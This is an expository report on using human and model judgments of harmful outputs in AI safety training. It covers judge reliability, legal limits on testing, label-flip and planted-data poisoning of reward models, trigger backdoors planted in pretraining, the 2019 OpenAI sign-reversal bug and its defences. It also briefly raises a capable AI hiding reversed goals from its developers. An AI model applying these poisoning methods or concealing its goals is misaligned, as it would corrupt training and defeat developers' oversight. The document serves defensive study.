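*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports one of the better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether responses gave usable harmful content, and a human annotator judged 185 of them without seeing its labels. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample, which included extra unsafe responses, covered English, Chinese and mixed-language text, and Claude was about equally reliable on each. Because there was only one annotator, the study can't show how far other people would have agreed.

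The same study shows why the percentage of matching labels can be misleading. Two judge models gave the same label for 95.2% of responses, but their κ was only 0.67. Most responses were safe, so two judges could have agreed about 85% of the time just by calling nearly everything safe.

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judge models scored outputs against twenty safety principles. For final responses, their scores correlated with those of three human annotators at 0.82 on average, slightly higher than the 0.78 among the annotators. This is good evidence that models can match ordinary annotators on ordinary cases. But the sample had only 80 examples, and a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's even if it rates every output as milder than they do.

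Error counts show more clearly what goes wrong. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, the best result among four judges, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses that it called safe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept spoken requests, the judge missed very little harm but flagged many safe responses. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found both kinds of error in judgments of how models that accept images responded to harmless prompts. The table shows the figures, with the last row calculated from the published rates.

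| Study | Harmful outputs the judge missed | Harmless outputs the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 13 of 112 (12%) | 1 of 88 (1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, harmless prompts only | 19 of 45 (42%) | 326 of 1,390 (23%) |

In the last study, people found harm in only 3.1% of the responses to harmless prompts. The judges, deciding by majority vote, flagged 352 responses, but only about 26 were harmful, so roughly 13 out of 14 flags were wrong. The judges tended to flag harmless responses that contained sensitive vocabulary and to miss subtle harm presented as information.

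The first row of the table may also make the judge look better than it is. The researchers chose 100 responses that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe, and people found harm in 99 of the first group and 13 of the second. If those rates held for 10,000 responses, of which the judge called 9,000 safe, it would correctly flag 990 harmful responses and miss 1,170. It would therefore miss more than half of the harmful responses, compared with 12% in the researchers' balanced sample.

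In *SARSteer*, all 43 of the judge's false alarms were refusals that went on to explain the danger, give advice on prevention or suggest a lawful alternative. Bai and colleagues hoped a "hostage negotiator" would give this kind of reply. A policy trained on this judge's labels could learn to favor a bare "I can't help" over these more helpful refusals.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were better at identifying explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Judges also often disagreed about the same input. When two judges contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, but the study measured consistency without human labels, so it can't show which one.

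### Who checks the judge?

A developer can fix a judge model that misses some kind of harm with better instructions or more training, but discovering the problem is harder. If the judge labels a harmful output as safe, its labels alone can't distinguish that output from a safe one. A second judge helps only when it makes different mistakes, and two models trained on similar text may agree on the same wrong labels.

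Only a judgment from outside the system can reveal a shared mistake, and for most kinds of harm this means a person has to judge a harmful output. Testing a judge can take far fewer of these human judgments than training a reward model from scratch. The judge tests above used between 80 and 2,869 examples, and a developer can reuse a good test set on many judges. But the examples have to include the harms in question, because a test with 200 responses about violence and hate speech would not measure how the judge handles poisoning.

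Developers can check some harmful outputs without asking people to judge them. They can run suspected malware on an isolated computer to see what it does, or compare a medicine dose with a reference book. A person can also write harmful examples for a test, so that their labels are known in advance. Someone still has to handle harmful material, but one person writing 50 examples is a much smaller burden than a team labelling 50,000. No such check exists for whether an insult is cruel or a persuasive message is manipulative, because the harm depends largely on how people react.

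### Judges that have seen little toxic text

Developers often filter abusive text out of the data a language model first trains on. This makes the model less likely to produce abuse, but may also make it worse at recognizing it.

In 2023, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Models trained without the most toxic documents produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. When the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead, the models became better at recognising it.

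In 2025, Li, Chen and colleagues added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts, to the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. With more of this text, toxic and harmless language became easier to tell apart in the model's activations. The model produced more toxic text before steering, but it was also easier to steer away from toxicity. After steering, a moderate amount of toxic training data gave better results than none.

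Both studies used small models, and neither tested a model trained without any toxic text, because no filter removes all of it. Current judge models are far larger and may need fewer toxic examples. The results suggest that the model that talks to users and the model that judges its outputs need not be trained on the same data. A developer could filter the first model's data heavily and leave more toxic text in the second's, since users never see what the judge writes.

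### Images that testers may not lawfully create

Asking a person to check an automated judge's decisions could be a crime for some material. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which UK and US law prohibit even when a model generates it.

Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that knowing possession of such material is a crime under US federal law. The law covers images indistinguishable from those of a real child, as well as drawings and computer-generated images that are obscene or lack serious artistic value, even if the child depicted doesn't exist. A tester who gets an image model to produce such a picture may therefore have committed an offence, whatever the reason for the test.

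According to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, federal law did not protect people who test AI models for such material as of September 2025. Arkansas and some other states allow adversarial testing, but their laws don't protect testers from federal prosecution. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had federal authority to handle the material. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, has to wait for partners who may lawfully store and review the material to tell it how well its models perform. One of its engineers told Mithani that the organisation would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer.

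Developers can test a proxy instead. Thorn suggests assuming that a model which can produce both images of children and images of nude adults can also combine the two. Early results from a team that includes the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles suggest that removing one of these abilities doesn't solve the problem. After the team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could still combine that concept with another, producing an image of a child wearing glasses. A proxy test can therefore warn of a danger, but passing it doesn't establish that a model is safe.

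Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that the most useful federal measure would be a narrow legal protection for companies that test their own models. The Department of Justice could also publicly promise not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for security researchers in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw the promise. Because offenders might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. The problem remained in April 2026, when OpenAI, in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), asked federal policymakers for clear protections for good-faith red-teaming with images and asked states to protect safety research.

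The UK has chosen to authorise particular testers. The law banned creating or possessing child sexual abuse images in all contexts, so most companies had relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. In November 2025, the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

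This proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The Act allows the Secretary of State to create legal defences for testers through regulations, which need Parliament's approval. Those defences can protect only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says that authorisations can carry conditions and fees, and that testers who break the conditions could face a fine.

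The Act also made it an offence to possess, adapt or supply a model optimised to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that the offence isn't aimed at ordinary AI developers and that the testing power can cover authorised organisations that need to possess such a model.

Text can also be illegal. In the UK, it is a crime to possess written guidance on sexually abusing children, and this is one of the offences for which the Act allows regulations to provide a testing defence. Others include extreme pornography offences and some offences involving intimate images of adults. But the defence covers testing whether a technology can produce prohibited material. Whether a company could keep the results and have annotators rank them as preference data would depend on the regulations and the conditions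 of its authorisation.

A model should refuse every request for these images, so there is little reason to want such a ranking. The model still has to draw the boundary of the category accurately, because if it refuses everything near that boundary, it will also refuse a parent who asks how to recognise abuse.

### Weapons and classified knowledge

Reading information about weapons is often legal, but most annotators couldn't tell whether a technical answer would work, and a developer wouldn't want to circulate one that did. Some nuclear information is classified, so only people with security clearance may see it.

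Developers therefore bring in vetted specialists. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency's experts supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to create synthetic test conversations. This allowed Anthropic to use the experts' judgment without its staff having to see classified material or the agency having to read users' conversations. In early tests, the classifier sorted about 96% of conversations correctly.

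Researchers also use proxies for dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need and removed the most sensitive ones before publication. A model that does badly on them probably can't give much expert help with a weapon, but a high score may reflect only knowledge of the neighbouring science. A specialist would have to examine the model's answers to find out whether it can go beyond that.

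## What happens when the judgments are reversed, by malice or by mistake?

Very few people are allowed to examine answers about nuclear or biological weapons, so each of their judgments has a large effect on training, and a wrong one does more damage than it would among thousands of recipe comparisons. The simplest kind of wrong judgment is a label flip, a preference record in which the better and worse outputs are swapped. An annotator can flip labels on purpose, which is a form of data poisoning (corrupting training data to change what a model learns). A tired annotator can also click the wrong button, and a programming error can reverse every judgment at once.

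### Why a few flips can matter

Suppose a dataset has 20 comparisons between a refusal and advice on poisoning a relative, and annotators preferred the refusal in 19 of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(19/1), or about 2.9 points. Reversing nine of the judgments for the refusal produces a 10–10 tie and reduces the gap to zero. Reversing one more puts the poisoning advice ahead. With 2,000 comparisons in the same ratio, 1,900 to 100, a tie requires 900 reversals.

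Flipping 45% of the labels takes nine false judgments in a set of 20 and 900 in a set of 2,000. One annotator could make nine in a few minutes, but to make 900, the same person would have to produce nearly half of all the data on the subject.

Flipped judgments do damage well before they produce a tie. One flip among the 20 comparisons lowers the gap from 2.9 points to 2.2, while one flip among the 2,000 lowers it by about 0.01. When honest annotators are unanimous, no finite gap fits their choices best, but a single flip limits the best-fitting gap to 2.9 points with 20 comparisons and 7.6 with 2,000. If the two outputs start out equally likely and β is 1, the ideal policy then gives the poisoning advice 5% of the time with the smaller dataset and 0.05% with the larger one.

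A neural reward model shares information between examples, so the actual numbers would differ. It learns from comparisons about robbery and weapons that people prefer refusals to plans, and those comparisons could outweigh nine flipped labels about poisoning. But through the same sharing, flipped labels on one subject can lower the scores of refusals on another subject where every label is correct.

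Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, derived bounds on the fewest label flips that can redirect a reward model. They analyse a simplified model that scores each output by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. In this model, the labels affect training only through the difference in features between preferred and rejected outputs, summed over all pairs. Two sets of flips that change this total equally have the same effect, even if one set contains far fewer flips. With a single feature, for example, flipping the label on one pair of outputs that differ by 1 has the same effect as flipping the labels on ten pairs that differ by 0.1.

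The number of labels flipped in a crude attack can overstate how many flips a reward model can withstand. Kusaka and colleagues found that the minimum number of flips needed was furthest below the crude attack's count when the model had few features relative to the number of comparisons, as is common in practice. A developer who lets an untrusted person label 1,000 comparisons should therefore prepare for more damage than 1,000 ordinary mistakes would cause. Their bounds are idealised because they treat each label as an adjustable probability and keep the features fixed, whereas developers often train the whole network.

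### Why red-team data are exposed

A filter that looks for suspicious words can't detect a flipped record in red-team data. Advice on poisoning someone would stand out in a collection of recipes, but it is expected in red-team data, and a flipped record contains exactly the same two outputs as a correct one. To find the flipped records, somebody has to judge the outputs again.

In Anthropic's collection, the same worker wrote the prompts and judged the replies. A malicious worker could have picked a subject that few others had covered and then given false judgments on it. About 20 workers produced most of the data, averaging about 4% of the total each, so one dishonest worker or stolen account could have affected a sizeable share of the labels. Nothing suggests that any of these workers acted in bad faith.

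Honest disagreement makes dishonest labels harder to notice, so judgments about severity are much harder to police than judgments about whether an answer is safe. The BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe. Someone who flipped a tenth of their labels would agree with the others about 75% of the time. To be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't chance, a developer would need roughly 150 answers labelled by both this person and someone else. The annotators agreed only 60.9% of the time on which of two answers was more harmful, and someone who flipped a tenth of those labels would agree with them 58.7% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 2,000 shared comparisons.

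### What small amounts of bad data have done

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that flipping the labels on about 0.5% of the harmlessness data cut a reward model's accuracy from 75% to 44% in cases the attacker chose. Affecting the final policy required flipping about 5%.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones, to make a model mention a particular company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. It added 1% to a Reddit preference dataset and about 5% to Anthropic's helpfulness data. The resulting reward models scored the planted kind of answer above the one people had originally preferred in 80–95% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the tone. For reward models without the added data, the range was 14–67%. Accuracy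 on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so a standard test would not have revealed the change.

They then trained policies for three rounds, each time keeping the answers that the reward model scored highest. In 18 of 24 cases, the planted kind of answer became steadily more common and finally made up at least 10% of answers. In 10 of the 12 cases with favourable mentions, it reached at least 95%, often whether or not the mention was relevant to the prompt. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant.

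Baumgärtner and colleagues had also planted answers in the data used to train the starting policy. They estimate that changing only the reward model's data would probably fail unless the starting policy already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. This fits the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies the starting policy's probabilities and so has little to amplify when an output is very rare. The experiment shows how strongly a little bad data can affect preferences, but because the planted mentions were propaganda or advertising rather than dangerous instructions, it doesn't show how easily such data can make a model dangerous.

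An attacker could also target an earlier stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 gave models of every size a hidden fault that made them write gibberish in particular circumstances. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

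This result concerns a low-stakes behaviour learned in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as getting round safeguards. Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in which the corrupted examples complied with harmful requests. Again, the number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the data. But those examples were answers to imitate, not comparisons between outputs, so we can't assume that 250 label flips would have a similar effect.

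The finding that the number matters more than the share is compatible with the example of 20 and 2,000 comparisons, where an attacker needed more flips when there was more honest data. The honest comparisons in that example concerned the same outputs as the flipped ones. Clean documents protect much less against a fault that appears only in circumstances they never mention. A developer can therefore have a very large dataset and still have almost no honest evidence about the part an attacker has chosen.

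### Defences and what they cost

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another judge the replies, so that no single person chooses both the subject and the verdict. The BeaverTails annotators already worked this way. But a second person then has to read the harmful material, and in a live conversation the prompt writer would also have to wait for the judge at every turn.

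Repeated labels help if most annotators are honest. Suppose 5% of annotators flip every label and the rest never make a mistake. With one judgment per pair, 5% of the labels will be wrong. With three judgments and a majority vote, about 0.7% will be wrong, but people will have to read three times as much harmful text. The vote also fails if one person controls two of the three accounts that judge a pair. It discards honest minority views along with dishonest ones.

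A developer can audit a random sample of the labels, but if nine labels in a large dataset are false, a 1% sample has only about a 9% chance of including any of them. Looking for outliers is more efficient. For example, the developer can predict each annotator's choices with a reward model trained on everyone else's, then reread the records where the prediction was most wrong. But an honest judgment from someone in a group the output mocks may also look like an outlier, so the auditor should read the flagged records instead of deleting them automatically.

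Outlier detection works least well where there are few comparisons, because the reward model has little basis for a prediction. But small sets of comparisons also take the least work to judge again in full. Three more people could review all 20 comparisons about poisoning with 60 judgments, whereas the same check on 2,000 comparisons would take 6,000. I think a developer with a limited budget should therefore have every comparison about rare and severe harms judged again, and audit only a sample of the rest.

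Planted data can be harder to find than flipped labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that detection would work poorly against their comparisons because the planted answers closely resembled the original ones. Separating the data sources was more promising. When they used a clean reward model to choose among a manipulated policy's answers, it picked few planted-style answers unless these were in the majority. To use this defence, a developer has to get the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the starting policy's data.

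Some training methods limit the effect of flipped labels that nobody finds. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies policies that describe each output by fixed features. If v is the difference between two outputs' features, flipping their label changes that pair's contribution to the training update by exactly βv, where β is a constant. The size of this change doesn't depend on whether the label is already false, so a developer can calculate which flips would do the most damage without knowing which labels are false.

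Yang and colleagues' simplest method, trimming, removes the pairs with the largest possible effect, up to the number of flips the developer fears. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the main experiment, they flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. The table shows the KL divergence between a policy trained on the correct labels and the policy each method produced, so 0 is perfect.

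| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the most influential pairs | Flips chosen to steer the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Existing correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Added penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and added penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

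Without any defence, judgments reversed to steer the policy moved it about seven times as far as the same number reversed at random. In this experiment, honest mistakes were therefore much less dangerous than malice at the same error rate.

No defence was best against every kind of flip. Trimming removed most of the effect when the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs that trimming discards. Against flips chosen to steer the policy, trimming was worse than doing nothing, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and discarded honest ones as well. The added penalty helped against these flips, and accounted for most of the benefit when combined with trimming. The correction for random errors did best against random flips but very badly against both kinds of chosen flips.

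These defences also do damage when there is little or nothing to defend against. Trimming scores zero in the first column only because the developer is assumed to know that all the labels are correct. Trimming 30% of the pairs unnecessarily moved the policy by 0.018. In a smaller experiment on Anthropic's data with 5% of the labels flipped, the undefended policy ended up 0.015 from the clean one, while the policy trained with trimming and the added penalty ended up 0.039 from it. Yang and colleagues call the 30% attack a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. If real attacks flip closer to 5% of the labels, the defence could easily do more damage than the attack.

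The main experiments used simple policies built on fixed features, so we can't assume that the results apply to a full language model. Distance from the clean policy also doesn't measure how harmful the outputs are. Trimming might be especially damaging for safety data, because a refusal and a detailed poisoning plan probably have very different features. A developer could discard the comparisons that most clearly teach a model what people consider harmful.

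### A sign error at OpenAI

In 2019, a bug at OpenAI reversed people's judgments without changing the preference data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). One task was to continue book passages in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and OpenAI used their choices for RLHF with a KL penalty.

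According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that scored as badly as possible. OpenAI had instructed people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

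It may seem odd that flipping the KL penalty kept the text fluent, since a reversed penalty should reward a policy for abandoning normal language. The formula that Ziegler and colleagues published suggests an explanation. If r is the reward model's score and D is the KL term, the policy should maximise

r − βD

Flipping the sign of this whole expression gives −r + βD, which rewards both low-scoring text and departures from ordinary English. If the bug then flipped the KL term back, the result was −r − βD. The policy would still be trained towards low scores, but the penalty would again keep it close to ordinary English. This is a reconstruction from the formula, not from the faulty code.

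The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested a control like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let anyone labelling outputs stop the training.

In the same project, OpenAI often discovered ordinary lapses in label quality only after training was complete. For some tasks, people judged new outputs while the policy trained, usually within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check their work. OpenAI recommended collecting judgments in large batches and training between batches, which would also give a developer time to look for flipped labels.

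OpenAI described the result of the sign error as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was bad by the reward model's learned standard, which ranked explicit text near the bottom. The researchers had asked for judgments on tone and style, not on weapons or poison, so the reward model had little basis for ranking dangerous instructions below obscenity. The accident did no reported harm, but it showed that a single bug can cause preference learning to train a model to produce what people dislike.

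### Is an accurate model of the worst dangerous?

With the sign reversed, the ideal policy multiplies each output's old probability by e^(−r/β) instead of e^(r/β). In the earlier robbery example, a plan that scores 2 points below the refusal would rise to 88% of outputs instead of falling to 12%. A wider gap makes the reversal more harmful. At 6 points, the plan would rise to 99.75% instead of falling to 0.25%.

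The risk of reversal is the basis of an argument against teaching a reward model too much about harm. If the model has learned only to tell a good recipe from a mediocre one, reversing its scores yields a bad recipe. But if it has learned to give a workable poisoning plan the lowest score, reversing its scores can yield that plan. Better judgments on harmful outputs would therefore make a bug or a theft more dangerous.

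Something similar has happened in chemistry. Drug-design software normally penalizes molecules it predicts to be toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes how researchers reversed this penalty so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. In under six hours, the software generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning, withheld operational details and never made the molecules. The review stresses that the demonstration shows how easily people can redirect such software but does not establish that the new molecules would be poisonous.

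The chemistry software could propose molecules that nobody had thought of, and its toxicity predictor could rank them without a human expert. By contrast, a reversed reward model for text mostly makes a policy more likely to write things it could already write. For insults or a vague robbery plan, that adds little to what people can find or invent themselves. The danger depends more on whether the reward model can recognise technical success than on whether it can recognise harm. If it can tell a working recipe for a weapon from a plausible but useless one, it could guide a search through many attempts.

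A reversed reward model might also fail to give its highest scores to what people consider worst. One model that Christian and colleagues tested gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of computer code, so a policy that maximised its reversed scores might write meaningless code. This protection is accidental and would weaken as developers collected better judgments on harmful outputs.

Checks can catch a complete reversal fairly easily. Before training, a developer can confirm that the reward model scores a refusal above a robbery plan. This test might have missed the 2019 bug, because the mistake was in how the training code used the reward model's scores, and the model itself could have been correct. The developer should therefore also sample the policy's outputs during training, score them with a separate classifier, and stop training automatically if the scores get worse. A reversed assistant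 would probably also refuse ordinary requests or answer them badly, which anyone testing it would notice. A partial reversal that affected only one rare kind of harm would be much harder to spot.

Another safeguard would be to give the lowest score to an output as harmless as a refusal, such as an empty reply, so that a reversed policy would produce that instead of something harmful. Suppose a refusal scores 0, a poisoning plan −10 and an empty reply −20, with β at 1. Before training, the model refuses 99% of the time, gives the plan 1% of the time, and gives an empty reply once in a million times. After a complete reversal, the ideal policy would give an empty reply about 69% of the time and the plan about 31%. Lowering the empty reply's score to −30 would cut the plan to about 2 outputs in 100,000. The safeguard would therefore work only if the harmless output scored low enough to make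 up for being rare. Someone reversing the scores deliberately could also remove the safeguard first.

Limiting access helps against theft and deliberate misuse. Chatbot users need only the policy, so a developer can keep the reward model private without affecting them. But keeping it private doesn't prevent the developer's own bugs, and it shuts out independent researchers. Christian and colleagues were able to study ten reward models because those models were open.

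Some people who worry about extreme risks fear that a very capable AI system with its goals reversed might pursue outcomes that people would consider worse than death. A common reply is that the system would behave badly early in training, while it was still weak, and somebody would switch it off. Others answer that the people in charge may be careless, or that an already capable system could hide the problem. The 2019 bug supports the worry about carelessness, since nobody was watching, but we can learn very little about a system that could deceive its developers from a small model that wrote obscene text overnight.

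I don't think any of this justifies leaving harmful outputs out of preference data. A reversal requires a bug or an attack, while a reward model trained only on helpfulness can overrate harmful outputs even when used as intended, as the below-chance accuracies that Bai and colleagues measured suggest. The risk of reversal does give developers a reason to be careful with reward models that can judge whether a weapon would work, and to keep them separate from those used to train ordinary chatbots.

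### Does publishing red-team data add risk?

Anthropic and the Peking University teams have published large collections of harmful outputs with people's judgments of them. Someone could use these to train a model to prefer harm, or read the answers for ideas. There is little direct evidence on whether this has happened, so the question is how much the data add to what people can already get.

Reversing the judgments on most of the published text would probably do very little. The outputs came from models of 2022 and 2023, and many are insults, vague plans or nonsense. Someone who wants a model that complies with harmful requests also doesn't need these collections. Souly and colleagues used existing models to produce the harmful answers for their fine-tuning experiments. Withholding one such dataset would not have stopped them or a moderately skilled attacker.

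Publishing the data also has benefits. It let Chehbouni and colleagues audit Anthropic's data and let the BeaverTails researchers reuse its prompts. If several developers train on the same judgments, fewer people have to read harmful text.

Anthropic has defended publishing a related study, on 250 corrupted documents. It acknowledged that the results might encourage attackers but judged that they would help defenders more. An attacker has to plant documents before the developer inspects the data and tests the model, so the developer has a chance to catch the attack. Attackers' main difficulty is also getting documents into a training set at all, and knowing how many they need doesn't solve that problem. This reasoning doesn't apply well to red-team data, because anyone can download a public dataset and its publisher has no later chance to inspect what people do with it.

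The case for withholding data is strongest for accurate technical answers about weapons, where a reader may learn from a label which of two methods an expert thinks would work. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark was published without its most sensitive questions for a similar reason. A developer could publish milder material openly and let only vetted researchers see the rest. To measure the remaining risk, specialists could compare the same model with and without training on the proposed release, and check whether the data made its answers more useful to an attacker.

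Someone could also circulate a copy of a public dataset with flipped labels, and developers who trained on it would end up with damaged models. Publishers can reduce this risk with little effort by posting a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone edits it. A matching checksum shows that a copy is identical to the original, but it can't detect labels that an annotator flipped before publication.
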